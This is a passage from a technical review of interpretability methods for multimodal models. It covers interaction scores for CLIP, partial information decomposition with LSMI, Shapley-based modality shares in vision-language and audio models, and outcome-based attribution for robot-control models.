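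They also apply the method to a late hidden layer rather than to the pixels and words, which saves a lot of computation. By that layer, each patch position has received information from other patches. A high score for a patch may therefore come partly from content elsewhere in the photograph.

### How well the derivative method finds objects

Moeller and colleagues tested their method by selecting an object's name in a caption and checking whether the highest-scoring image patch was inside the box that people had drawn around the object. For OpenAI's CLIP on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, it was 79.0% of the time, compared with 54.6% for an earlier method, Interaction-CAM. They show that Interaction-CAM is a special case of their method with a single step and references of zero, so the extra steps along the path probably explain much of the gain.

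InteractionLIME reached only 34.9%, but this result is less certain. Its code was not available, so the result comes from a reimplementation, which was very sensitive to its settings.

They also looked at photographs of two different objects, both mentioned in the caption. The score between a word and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases. The score between a word and the other object was negative in 65.6%, which suggests that CLIP often counts a mismatch against the caption instead of ignoring it. Among the badly located objects they examined, about half came from scenes such as bathrooms and baseball fields, where certain objects usually appear together.

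These results depend on both the explanation method and CLIP. If the highest score falls outside the box, the method may have failed, or it may have correctly shown that CLIP relies on the surroundings. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) instead uses the method to predict which parts of a picture people prefer to look at. Agreement with human gaze would not prove that the scores describe CLIP correctly either.

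### Two tests with opposite results

Baniecki and colleagues compared FIxLIP with the derivative method, which they call XCLIP, and with methods that give one score per part. One of these is Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based heatmap method for CLIP.

The insertion/deletion test checks whether an explanation can identify which parts of an input give a high or low similarity. For every possible number of parts k, it works as follows:

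1. Use the explanation to choose the k parts that should give the highest similarity.
2. Use it again to choose the k parts that should give the lowest.
3. Run CLIP on both sets and record the difference between the two similarities.

An explanation's score is the total difference over all values of k, and random explanations score zero on average. If an explanation gives each part one score, the best set is the k parts with the highest scores. But if it scores pairs, the value of a part depends on which others are present, so Baniecki and colleagues search for good sets with a greedy algorithm that adds one part at a time.

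Their pointing game uses a collage of four pictures, such as a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball, with a caption that names between one and four of them. A pair score counts as correct if it is positive between a word and its own picture, or negative between a word and one of the other pictures. The result is the share of the total absolute score that is correct. The table shows results for the version of CLIP with 49 patches:

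| Method | 1 object named | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Derivative method | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

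Grad-ECLIP's low scores result almost entirely from how the test is scored. A first-order method produces only one heatmap of the collage, which is the same for every word. If all its scores are positive and the caption names all four objects, exactly a quarter of the total counts as correct, however good the heatmap is. Grad-ECLIP's 0.28 is close to that value. The test therefore shows that matching words to pictures requires pair scores, but it doesn't show that Grad-ECLIP's heatmap is wrong.

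Baniecki and colleagues give 0.25 as the score of a random baseline. This is too low for methods that assign both positive and negative scores, because random signs would be correct half of the time and score about 0.5. FIxLIP and the derivative method still score well above 0.5.

The derivative method performs best when the caption names two or more objects, but it does poorly on insertion/deletion, where FIxLIP does much better. FIxLIP also finds parts whose removal increases the similarity. As expected, it works better with p = 0.7 while at least half of the input remains, and with p = 0.3 when less than half does.

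### Why the missing terms could explain both results

Baniecki and colleagues think the derivative method does poorly on insertion/deletion because it scores only pairs of one patch and one word. Predicting the similarity of a partly masked input also requires scores for single patches, single words, pairs of patches and pairs of words. The pointing game doesn't use these other scores, so omitting them doesn't affect the method's results there.

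An invented example shows how this can happen. A photograph has two patches of a dog and one of a ball, and the caption contains "dog" and "ball". Each dog patch has a pair term of +6 with "dog", and the ball patch has one of +5 with "ball". The two dog patches have a pair term of −5 with each other, because the second one adds little once the first is present. All other terms are zero. Compare two ways of keeping four of the five parts:

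| Parts kept | Cross-modal terms only | All terms |
|---|---|---|
| Both dog patches, "dog", "ball" | 12 | 7 |
| One dog patch, the ball patch, "dog", "ball" | 11 | 11 |

An explanation with only cross-modal terms ranks the first set higher, although the second has the higher similarity. Yet it would get a perfect score in the pointing game, because every cross-modal term has the right sign. Such an explanation also cannot rank sets of patches when all the words are removed, because without single terms it makes the same prediction for every set.

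This explanation is plausible, but FIxLIP also has an advantage because the insertion/deletion test removes parts by the same rule that FIxLIP uses to fit its formula. The derivative method never uses those masked inputs. It follows a path in a hidden layer to a black image and padding tokens. Deleting the single terms and the pairs within each modality from FIxLIP's formula would test the explanation directly, by showing whether FIxLIP's results become as poor as the derivative method's.

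Moeller and colleagues also ran an easier version of the test, keeping the caption whole and removing only image patches, starting with those their method scored highest. For OpenAI's CLIP, the area under the similarity curve was 16.33, compared with 20.47 when patches were removed in random order (lower is better). The other methods they tried scored between 20.25 and 23.97. Their method therefore ranks patches well when the caption stays fixed, although it predicts poorly what happens when both patches and words are removed.

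Baniecki and colleagues also checked how well each explanation ranks the similarities of 1,000 randomly masked copies of an input. Methods unrelated to FIxLIP reached correlations of only about 0.5. On masks drawn with a given p, the version of FIxLIP fitted with that p did best, as expected, since each version minimises its error on that kind of mask. But the p = 0.7 version did much better on masks drawn with p = 0.3 than the p = 0.3 version did on masks drawn with p = 0.7, which supports using a higher p.

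The derivative method is good for seeing which region CLIP matches to a phrase, while FIxLIP is better for predicting how the similarity changes when parts of the input are missing. FIxLIP needs only the model's scores, whereas the derivative method needs access to the encoders. The derivative method's official code also ran out of memory on the 196-patch version of CLIP when captions had more than 24 tokens.

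### Grouping the words of a medical caption

FIxLIP can split up medical terms because a token may be only a fragment of a word. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues, 2026) studies BiomedCLIP, a dual encoder trained on scientific images and text. Its example is "saddle embolus", a kind of blood clot in the lungs, which becomes "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". A mask that keeps "sad" and removes "dle" produces a meaningless caption, and the importance of the diagnosis is spread over four fragments.

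Their version of FIxLIP merges tokens into larger players, so that a mask keeps or removes a whole group. They compare four ways of dividing the caption: the original tokens, whole words, noun phrases, and groups that use a parse tree to join a word to its modifiers. The last option makes "saddle embolus" one player. With the original tokens, much of the importance went to the general word "angiogram", but after grouping, most of it went to "saddle embolus".

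On captions of fewer than ten words, the parse-tree groups scored 0.79 on insertion/deletion, compared with 0.73 for the original tokens. This gain is small relative to the variation in scores between captions (0.41 and 0.34). On captions of more than 30 words, the original tokens scored slightly higher. Rymarski and colleagues suggest that separate tokens may capture BiomedCLIP's scattered reliance on adverbs and background detail, which grouping hides. If the model does rely on such details, grouping makes the explanation easier to read but less faithful.

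Grouping looked clearly better on adjusted R², which is the share of the variation in similarity that the formula explains, minus a penalty for the number of terms. On long captions with 50,000 masks, adjusted R² fell below zero for two of the explanations based on the original tokens. But ordinary R², which has no penalty, was comparable across the four options, so much of the advantage comes from having fewer terms. The grouped formula also has an easier task, because it never has to predict the similarity when only part of a phrase is missing.

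Grouping also hides the interactions within each group. If "left breast" is one player, its score cannot show whether the model used the word "left". The groups also depend on the parser, which separated "breast" from "nodule" in one caption although both words described the same finding.

The explanations revealed some worrying behaviour. In an X-ray with an arrow pointing to a nodule, BiomedCLIP matched the word "nodule" more strongly to the arrow than to the nodule. When Rymarski and colleagues turned another scan upside down, the image-text similarity fell from 0.459 to 0.306, and the numbers printed on the image became the main contributors. These two examples do not show how often the model relies on such marks. Erasing the arrow and measuring the similarity again would show how much the arrow mattered.

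## Measuring shared and combined information for one sample

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, divides the information that two modalities hold about a target into redundancy (R), information unique to each modality (U₁ and U₂) and synergy (S). For a photograph and a caption, redundancy is the information about the right answer that both hold, and synergy is the information that only the two together provide. FIxLIP and MultiSHAP do not distinguish between redundancy and synergy in this sense.

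### Three equations and four unknowns

The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average amount by which seeing X reduces uncertainty about Y. With natural logarithms, the result of a fair coin toss carries ln 2 = 0.693 nats, which is the same as one bit. Two modalities give three such quantities:

I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

The three lines contain four unknowns, so one unknown needs a separate definition, as Finn and Lizier (2018) point out in *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices*. Subtracting the first two lines from the third leaves S − R, so the data determine the difference between synergy and redundancy but not the size of either.

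An example from Finn and Lizier shows how much depends on the missing definition. The label is 1 or 2 with equal probability. On each sample, one modality, chosen at random, shows the label and the other shows 0. Each modality alone carries half a bit on average, and together they carry one bit. These amounts are equally consistent with half a bit of uniqueness in each modality and nothing else, or with half a bit of redundancy, half a bit of synergy and no uniqueness. Several published definitions give the second answer because they consider only how each modality relates to the label, and both relate to it in the same way. Finn and Lizier argue that all the information is unique because the two modalities never show the label on the same sample.

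### When information is negative

For a single sample with input x and correct label y, the corresponding quantity is the pointwise information:

i(x; y) = ln [ p(y|x) / p(y) ]

The information that an input x gives about the correct label is positive if x makes that label more likely and negative if x makes it less likely. If a photograph lowers the correct label's probability from 0.5 to 0.1, its information is ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. Finn and Lizier call such an input misinformative. An input's information is never negative when averaged over the labels that can occur with it, so a misinformative input helps on average but misleads on this sample.

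The three equations also hold for each sample, with r, u₁, u₂ and s in place of the capitals. The missing definition cannot simply set r to the smaller of i(x₁; y) and i(x₂; y), because either can be negative. If a photograph contributes −1 and a caption +2, r would be −1, which makes little sense as the part of the caption's information that the photograph shares.

Finn and Lizier avoid this by splitting the information into two parts that cannot be negative when the inputs are discrete:

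i(x; y) = h(x) − h(x|y), where h(x) = −ln p(x) and h(x|y) = −ln p(x|y)

An unusual photograph has a large h(x), and a photograph that is unusual among samples with the same label has a large h(x|y). A photograph that is rare overall but common among photographs of dogs is therefore strong evidence for "dog".

They justify the split by what an observation rules out. Seeing x rules out every case in which x did not occur. h(x) reflects how much probability this removes in total, and h(x|y) reflects how much it removes from the correct label. For each part, they define the overlap between two modalities as the smaller of the two modalities' values, because i(x; y) depends only on how much probability x rules out, not on which wrong labels that probability belonged to.

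### LSMI, step by step

*Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level* applies this definition to continuous features from trained encoders. Its method, LSMI, works as follows:

1. Take three trained classifiers, which predict the label from the first modality, from the second, and from both. Their probabilities for the correct label give i(x₁; y), i(x₂; y) and i(x₁, x₂; y).
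2. Train a small entropy estimator for each modality. It learns a probability density for the features, and minus the logarithm of that density at x is the estimate of h(x). The average estimate can't fall below the true entropy, so training pushes it down as far as it will go.
3. Use Bayes' rule to get h(x|y) = h(x) + ln p(y) − ln p(y|x) for each modality.
4. Calculate the redundancy, r = min[h(x₁), h(x₂)] − min[h(x₁|y), h(x₂|y)].
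5. Solve the three equations for the rest: u₁ = i(x₁; y) − r, u₂ = i(x₂; y) − r, and s = i(x₁, x₂; y) − r − u₁ − u₂.

For XOR, these values can be calculated by hand. Each modality is a fair coin showing 0 or 1, and the label is 1 if the coins differ. Both values of a coin have probability 1/2, so h(x₁) = h(x₂) = ln 2. Knowing the label doesn't make either value of a coin more likely, so h(x₁|y) and h(x₂|y) are also ln 2, and r = ln 2 − ln 2 = 0. Neither coin alone carries any information about the label, so both uniqueness values are 0. Together the coins raise the probability of the correct label from 1/2 to 1, a gain of ln 2, so the synergy is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. On a slightly noisy version of this data, LSMI's estimates were 0.691 for synergy, 0.000 for redundancy and 0.001 for the uniqueness of each modality.

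The result for OR, where the label is 1 if at least one coin shows 1, is more puzzling. With clean coins, the formula in step 4 gives an average redundancy of 0.389 and a uniqueness of −0.173 for each modality, but LSMI's published estimates are 0.215 for redundancy and about zero for uniqueness. These estimates agree with the ground truth in the same table, which uses an older definition from 2014 that differs from LSMI's own and allows no negative values.

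### Results on real data

The researchers ran LSMI on datasets of video, sound, images and text. These are the averages, in nats, for four of them:

| Dataset | R | U₁ | U₂ | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetic-Sounds (actions, from sound and video) | 3.28 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Food-101 (dishes, from images and text) | 4.19 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| UR-Funny (humour, from video and text) | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
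| CMU-MOSEI (sentiment, from video and text) | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The broad pattern is believable, since a dish's name and its picture give largely the same information, while a joke often depends on how someone delivers a line. On Food-101, LSMI's values correlated with human ratings at 0.98 for redundancy and 0.95 for the uniqueness of the text. The agreement was worse on Kinetic-Sounds, where people rated the two modalities' uniqueness at 1.61 and 1.45 on a scale from 0 to 5, but LSMI's values for both were close to zero.

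The category averages also look sensible. In Kinetic-Sounds, redundancy was highest for instruments such as organs and bagpipes, which are easy to recognise by sight or sound. Shovelling snow ranked high for visual uniqueness, blowing one's nose for audio uniqueness, and ripping paper and tickling for synergy.

LSMI is fast because it models each modality separately. It took 504 seconds on Food-101, compared with more than 16 hours for BATCH, an earlier estimator that models both modalities and the label jointly. With three modalities, however, LSMI can only analyse them in pairs.

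The scores can also be used to improve models. Fine-tuning ImageBind, a model that maps different modalities into one space, on samples with high redundancy gave 87.7% accuracy on Kinetic-Sounds, compared with 85.4% for fine-tuning on all the data and 85.0% for samples with low redundancy. On CREMA-D, a dataset of spoken emotions, the corresponding figures were 80.1%, 79.5% and 78.2%. Weighting by the scores also helped when training a smaller model to imitate a larger one and when combining the predictions of several models. These uses need only a helpful ranking of samples, so they would work even if the values were wrong.

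### Rescaling one modality

The values depend on the units of the features. Multiplying all d features of the first modality by a constant c spreads the same probability over a volume cᵈ times as large. The density falls by that factor, so h(x₁) and h(x₁|y) both rise by d ln c. Their difference, i(x₁; y), stays the same, as it should, because changing units adds no information. But step 4 compares the first modality's entropies with the second's, and that comparison changes.

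In this invented example, the first modality carries 2 nats, the second 0.5, and the two together 2.2:

| Added to the first modality's entropies | h(x₁), h(x₁ given y) | h(x₂), h(x₂ given y) | r | u₁ | u₂ | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 3 | 6, 5.5 | 2.0 | 0 | −1.5 | 1.7 |
| 1.5 | 6.5, 4.5 | 6, 5.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 9, 7 | 6, 5.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.2 |

From the top row to the bottom row, the redundancy falls to a quarter of its value and the synergy almost disappears, although the sample and all three classifiers' probabilities are the same. Very little rescaling is needed to cause this change. Scaling up a vector of 400 features by 1% adds 400 × ln 1.01, or about 4.

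Finn and Lizier's discrete version doesn't have this problem, since renaming a coin's outcomes doesn't change their probabilities. Using densities also undermines the reason for the split. A density can be greater than 1, which makes h(x) negative, so the two parts no longer have the guaranteed sign that made comparing them reasonable.

When both minima select the same modality, the redundancy equals that modality's own information, and its uniqueness is zero whatever the other modality contains. This seems to happen often in the published results. One of the two uniqueness values is at or near zero in every row of the real-data table, and it is 0.000 for all nine training methods compared on Kinetic-Sounds. A modality may really have no unique information, but one of the Food-101 examples is hard to explain that way. The image was missing, and LSMI gave a redundancy of −1.5, a text uniqueness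 of 6.1, and zero for image uniqueness and synergy. The image's own information was therefore −1.5 and the text's was 4.6, about as much as a sample can carry about one of 101 equally likely dishes. A redundancy of −1.5 should mean that the two modalities share some misleading evidence, yet the text identified the dish almost perfectly.

The circuit tests could not have revealed the problem. In all three circuits (XOR, OR, and a mixture of XOR and NOT), the expected redundancy equals the information of the less informative modality, so an estimator that always selected that modality would pass.

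The description of LSMI does not mention normalising the features. Scaling each feature to a variance of 1 would remove arbitrary units, but a longer vector would still tend to have higher entropy. An independent, normally distributed feature with variance 1 contributes about 1.42 nats, so 768 such features have about 363 nats more entropy than 512. Both minima would then come from the shorter vector on practically every sample.

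*Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (Ehrlich, Schick-Poland and colleagues, 2023) defines redundancy as what one learns from being told that at least one of two readings occurred, but not which. Ehrlich and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty in their continuous version, which depends on the relative scale of the inputs, such as whether a height is in centimetres or feet. Depending on the data, they suggest rescaling, standardising, or using copula densities, which in effect replace each value with its rank. *A partial information decomposition for discrete and continuous variables* (2021) proves that a related measure does not depend on units, but Ehrlich and colleagues note that the proof gives no practical way to calculate it.

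LSMI's definition can also go wrong when units don't matter. Suppose the first modality is a fair coin, the label is a copy of it, and the second modality is an unrelated fair coin. Then h(x₁) = h(x₂) = h(x₂|y) = ln 2 and h(x₁|y) = 0, so r = ln 2. The definition counts all of the first coin's information as redundant with the second coin, which is unrelated to the label. The second coin gets a uniqueness of −ln 2, which a synergy of ln 2 offsets. Ehrlich and colleagues' measure also finds redundancy in this example, 0.415 bits. However, in the example where the label appears in one modality at a time, LSMI's formula gives the answer Finn and Lizier wanted, while the older definitions find no uniqueness.

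### Information about the label

LSMI uses a set of features and three classifiers to estimate the information in the data, rather than to explain the output of one given model. The model someone wants to explain may be one of those classifiers, but retraining another, such as the image-only classifier, can change the estimated redundancy without changing the model being explained.

An experiment on Kinetic-Sounds shows this dependence. The researchers varied how many separate layers a network used for each modality before combining the two. With no separate layers, average redundancy was 1.24 and synergy was 1.45. With four, redundancy was 2.34 and synergy was 0.18. The total stayed at 3.42. The researchers conclude that early fusion encourages a model to learn synergy. But because U₂ was zero throughout, all the information except synergy was information that the first modality provided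 alone (R + U₁), and this rose from 1.98 to 3.24. Synergy may therefore have been high with early fusion because the network extracted less from that modality on its own.

The values also depend on the correct label, which a user often doesn't have. When the researchers gave one sample a wrong label, its redundancy fell from 4.615 to −13.719, although its inputs were the same. We can probably learn little about the sample from the size of that drop, because the new total, −13.806, equals ln(101 × 10⁻⁸), which suggests that the code sets a minimum probability of 10⁻⁸.

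*Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning*, which shares two of LSMI's authors, trains a new model instead of revising the estimator. The model has separate components for redundancy, uniqueness and synergy, and another network that weights them for each sample. On an artificial mixture of AND, OR and XOR, where the true shares were 25.5% redundancy and 74.5% synergy, its components gave 26.8% and 69.1%, with the remaining 4.1% going to uniqueness. The researchers say they did not design the method for measurement. The method also describes the newly trained model, so it can't explain an existing backbone.

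### Why a negative interaction need not mean redundancy

Papers on Shapley interactions often interpret a negative value as a sign that two inputs repeat each other. Information theory partly supports this, but only if v(S) is the information that S carries about the label. The second-order difference is then i(x₁, x₂; y) − i(x₁; y) − i(x₂; y), which equals synergy minus redundancy, s − r. A negative value means redundancy exceeds synergy, but both could still be large.

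With any other output, even that weaker conclusion can fail. In the glass-table example, the probability of "glass" was 0.1 with no input, 0.3 with the photograph, 0.4 with the question and 0.9 with both, so the interaction in probability was +0.3. If "glass" is correct and 0.1 is its prior probability, the photograph provides ln 3 = 1.10 nats of information, the question ln 4 = 1.39 and the two together ln 9 = 2.20. The interaction in information, s − r, is therefore −0.29, the opposite sign from the interaction in probability.

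XOR is a more extreme example. Suppose a model returns 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise, and removing an input sets it to 0. When both inputs are 1, the second-order difference is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. Yet XOR is the standard example of pure synergy, with no redundancy. If we explained the score for the opposite answer instead, the interaction would be +2, but the synergy would be the same.

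Redundancy can also occur without interaction. In the earlier dataset where every dog photograph came with a dog caption, the model added 1 for each, and its interaction was zero under marginal replacement. But the photograph and caption were completely redundant about whether the pair concerned a dog.

### Decomposing the decisions of multimodal language models

Two studies decompose the answers of large multimodal models. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) computes four non-negative terms by optimising over whole probability distributions. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that take video, sound and text. Its target is the model's own distribution over possible answers, so its decomposition is closer to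 an explanation of the model than LSMI's is.

They keep the written question T fixed and divide up what the video V and the audio A add to it:

I(Y; V, A | T) = U_video + U_audio + R + S

To get the model's answers without one stream, the method replaces that stream's embeddings with random noise that has the same mean and variance in each dimension. It also averages each stream's tokens into a single vector. The BATCH estimator then searches for a pairing of videos with audio clips that minimises the unique information while keeping each stream's relation to the answers fixed. The result depends on the choice of noise, and the averaging discards the order of events.

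The models, VITA-1.5 and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, answered questions about music videos. Even on questions meant to require both video and audio, most of the information behind the answers was unique to one of them, more often the video. Pairing questions with the wrong video or the wrong audio supported this finding. Information from the video began to affect the answers at an earlier layer than information from the audio or from the combination of the two.

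These profiles describe datasets. BATCH also produces a contribution for each sample. The contributions average to the dataset's totals, but Fang and colleagues treat them as diagnostic signals rather than true pointwise values. A sample's contribution depends on which other samples are in its batch, so they average it over 50 random batches.

They used these contributions to choose training weights for vision-language models. After setting negative contributions to zero, they calculated each sample's shares of synergy and of information unique to the text. They also measured how much more confident the model was with both inputs than with the better single input. Samples with a large gain in confidence but little synergy or text-only information received a weight of 3. Samples that relied most on the text received 0.5, and the rest received 1. Compared with equal weights and other weighting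 schemes, fine-tuning with these weights improved reasoning and the use of image content in models that already relied on both modalities, but the benefit varied with the model. As with LSMI's applications, this shows that the scores can help select training data. It is weaker evidence that a sample with a high synergy score needed both inputs, particularly since a model can become more confident in a wrong answer.

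## Models that write answers or control robots

Researchers can treat a language model as a classifier when it answers a multiple-choice question, because the answer is a single token with a probability. Many multimodal models write whole sentences instead, and some control robots. Researchers have to turn these sequences of words or movements into a number before they can explain them.

### Three ways to score an answer

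A language model writes one token at a time, and each token's probability depends on the input and on the tokens already written. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, so their logarithms add up. There are three main value functions for written answers:

| Value function | What zero interaction means | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the original answer | Each modality multiplies the answer's probability by a fixed factor, whether or not the other is present | Probabilities for any chosen text |
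| Log-probability of each token | The same for one token, given the words before it | Probabilities for any chosen text |
| Similarity of a new answer to the original | The effects add up on the chosen similarity scale | Text only |

The first two keep fixed the answer that the model wrote from the full input. Researchers then mask parts of the input and calculate how likely the model would be to write the same words. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) averages the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (Morais and Fuentes, 2025) adds up the tokens' logits. Like any single logit, that sum can rise without the answer becoming more likely.

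When the answer is fixed, computing the interaction between whole modalities takes little compute. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) masks the image alone, the text alone and then both, and records how much the answer's log-probability drops each time. It uses Shapley values to divide the joint effect between the modalities, but the same runs also give the interaction. If the log-probability drops by 2, 3 and 4 respectively, the interaction is 2 + 3 − 4 = 1.

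A single score for the whole answer can hide differences between words. If the interaction is +0.8 for one word and −0.5 for the next, the score for the two together is only +0.3. Scoring each word separately avoids this, but the earlier words then act as an extra input.

Suppose a video's soundtrack contains the cry of a baby who is out of view, and the model writes "baby crying". Silencing the soundtrack lowers the probability of "baby" from 0.6 to 0.05. Once "baby" is written, the probability of "crying" falls only from 0.8 to 0.5. The sound seems to matter little for "crying" because the word "baby" already makes it likely. The probability of the whole answer falls from 0.48 to 0.025, so the score for the whole answer captures the sound's effect.

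In *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in nine models that describe videos with sound. Their method, MALT, divides each word's logit among the video, the audio, the prompt and the text written so far, with separate terms for the parts that belong to none of these. When they replaced the video with black frames or the audio with silence, the text written so far contributed more in every model.

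The other modality often compensated too. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, black frames lowered the video's contribution to the logit of words that name a sound's source, such as "baby", by an average of 7.02. The audio's contribution rose by 3.17 and the earlier text's by 1.36. With smaller changes elsewhere, the logit fell by only 3.30.

Such compensation should produce a negative interaction, since removing the audio matters less when the video can replace it. Cascone and colleagues did not report interactions, but one of their comparisons fits this. In the same model, the sign of the audio's contribution matched the effect of silencing the audio for only 48% of words, but it matched the sign of the audio's Shapley value for 95%. The Shapley value also includes the effect of silencing the audio when the video is already missing.

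### When a closed model returns only text

When a model's probabilities aren't available, one can compare each new answer with the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried several measures, including the similarity of the two texts' embeddings and the probability that one text implies the other. For some models and tasks, these measures gave importance scores close to those from log-probabilities. But their tests covered only scores for single parts of a text, and interaction scores are less robust.

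Suppose a model can answer "glass" or "wood" and always writes the likelier word. The original answer is "glass", and the similarity between the two words is 0.3. In both rows below, the image and the question each add 2 to the log-odds of "glass":

| Log-odds (nothing, image, text, both) | Answers | Interaction in log-odds | Interaction in similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, −1, 1 | wood, wood, wood, glass | 0 | +0.7 |
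| −1, 1, 1, 3 | wood, glass, glass, glass | 0 | −0.7 |

The interactions in the last column arise only because the written answer switches abruptly when the log-odds cross zero. The similarity measure also matters, because a harmless rewording can lower the score.

Some closed models return probabilities for a few likely tokens. In their dermatology test, Hasić and colleagues gave such a model five answer options and read the probabilities of the first answer token. If an interface returns only text, one can estimate the probability of the original answer by repeating each masked question and counting how often that answer comes back. This is practical only for short answers and multiplies the number of runs.

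### MM-SHAP on models that write

In 2024 Parcalabescu and Frank, in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, applied MM-SHAP's modality shares to four vision-language models with 7 billion parameters each. They computed Shapley values for every output token, rescaled them so that their absolute values added up to 1, and averaged them over the output. These are the text shares on 100 questions from VQA, a dataset of questions about photographs:

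| Model | Accuracy | Answer | Explanation after the answer | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 72% | 87% | 63% | 61% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 39% | 97% | 69% | 71% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 61% | 89% | 84% | 83% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 86% | 85% | 83% | 83% |

Parcalabescu and Frank found text shares between 84% and 97% for answers on all their datasets, which also included questions from GQA and tests of choosing the right caption. They conclude that these models rely heavily on text, but rely more on the image when explaining their answers than when giving them.

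A model with a high text share can still depend on the image. Suppose an answer depends on four words of the question and one image patch, and v is 1 when all five are present and 0 otherwise. Each part has a Shapley value of 1/5, so the text share is 80%, even though the model cannot answer without the patch. Comparing answers with explanations is also difficult, because the averaging keeps plus and minus signs. If a patch supports one word and counts against another, its contributions can cancel out, and a long explanation gives more opportunity for this than a one-word answer.

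Later studies of other models found that the shares depend strongly on the task. Morais and Fuentes gave two audio-language models multiple-choice questions about music. Qwen-Audio answered 44% correctly with an audio share of 23%, while MU-LLaMA answered 30% correctly with an audio share of 50%. When they asked Qwen-Audio to describe the clips instead, its audio share rose to 73%. Even with a low audio share, Qwen-Audio could use the right moment in the recording. When it wrote "bell", positive contributions came from the part of the clip where the bell rang.

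Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026), in *Dr. SHAP-AV*, studied six speech recognition models that also use video of the speaker's lips. For most models, the audio share fell from 63–73% with clean speech to 39–46% when noise was ten times as powerful as the speech. The researchers interpret this as a persistent bias towards audio, because they expected the models to rely much more on video in such noise. However, the shares use absolute values, so noise that pushes a model away from a word counts as much as clear speech that supports it.

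The balance can also change within one sentence, which a single share for the whole output would hide. On the 20 longest clean recordings, the audio share rose over the course of the output from 65% to 71% in Whisper-Flamingo and from 63% to 72% in Omni-AVSR, while in AV-HuBERT it changed by less than 3 percentage points.

### Why TokenSHAP plus PixelSHAP is not enough

TokenSHAP and PixelSHAP both work when only the model's text output is available. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) removes words from a prompt, has the model answer again, and compares the new answer with the original by the words they share, giving rare words more weight. A word's score is the average similarity for prompts that contain it minus the average for prompts that don't. If all subsets of words are equally likely, this score is a Banzhaf value rather than a Shapley value. TokenSHAP always includes the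 prompts with exactly one word missing, which gives extra weight to inputs close to the original.

PixelSHAP, introduced in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025), applies the idea to objects in an image. It uses one model to detect the objects and another to trace their outlines. It then hides different combinations of objects while keeping the question the same, and compares the embeddings of the answers. Hiding only an object's exact shape leaves a recognisable silhouette, and covering it with a rectangle can hide its neighbours, so Goldshmidt uses a rectangle that leaves neighbouring objects visible.

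With that rule, PixelSHAP's top-ranked object was the one the question was about in 60.6% of cases for GPT-4o and 67.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 37.5% for choosing the most central object. GPT-4o wrote the questions and named the target objects, so the test measures whether PixelSHAP finds the relevant object, which may not be the one the model used.

Running TokenSHAP on the question and PixelSHAP on the photograph still doesn't measure how a word and an object interact. TokenSHAP would keep the photograph whole, and PixelSHAP keeps the question whole, so neither runs the model with a word and an object missing together. Suppose the similarity is 1 for the full input, 0.6 without the word and 0.6 without the object. If it is 0.2 without both, the interaction is 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0, but if it is 0.6 without both, the interaction is 0.4. The two methods would give the same scores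 in either case.

PixelSHAP's heatmaps change with the question, but the difference between two heatmaps doesn't measure an interaction, because each is computed relative to the model's original answer to its own question. The solution is to treat words and objects as players in the same game and sometimes mask both at once. Goldshmidt leaves joint analysis of images and text to future work.

### IMPACT-VLA: whole runs of a robot

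A robot's movements change what its cameras record next, so measuring how much masking an input changes the next movement misses later effects. *IMPACT-VLA*, from September 2026, therefore defines v(S) as the probability that the robot completes its task.

The researchers tested the method on OpenVLA-OFT, a robot-control model, in 30 simulated tasks. The model receives images from a third-person camera and a wrist camera, readings of the robot's own position, and a written instruction. The method works as follows:

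1. Run the robot with all its inputs and keep one successful run as a reference.
2. Divide that run into phases at points where the movements change abruptly. The tasks had between three and six phases.
3. Treat each modality in each phase as a separate block, such as the wrist camera in phase 2. Five phases give 20 blocks.
4. For a set S of blocks, run the robot again from the same starting state. Blocks in S receive real inputs, and the others receive an average image, an average position or an empty instruction.
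5. Record whether the robot succeeds.

The real inputs come from the new run, not from a recording, so if an average wrist image in phase 1 makes the gripper miss an object, the cameras show that miss in phase 2.

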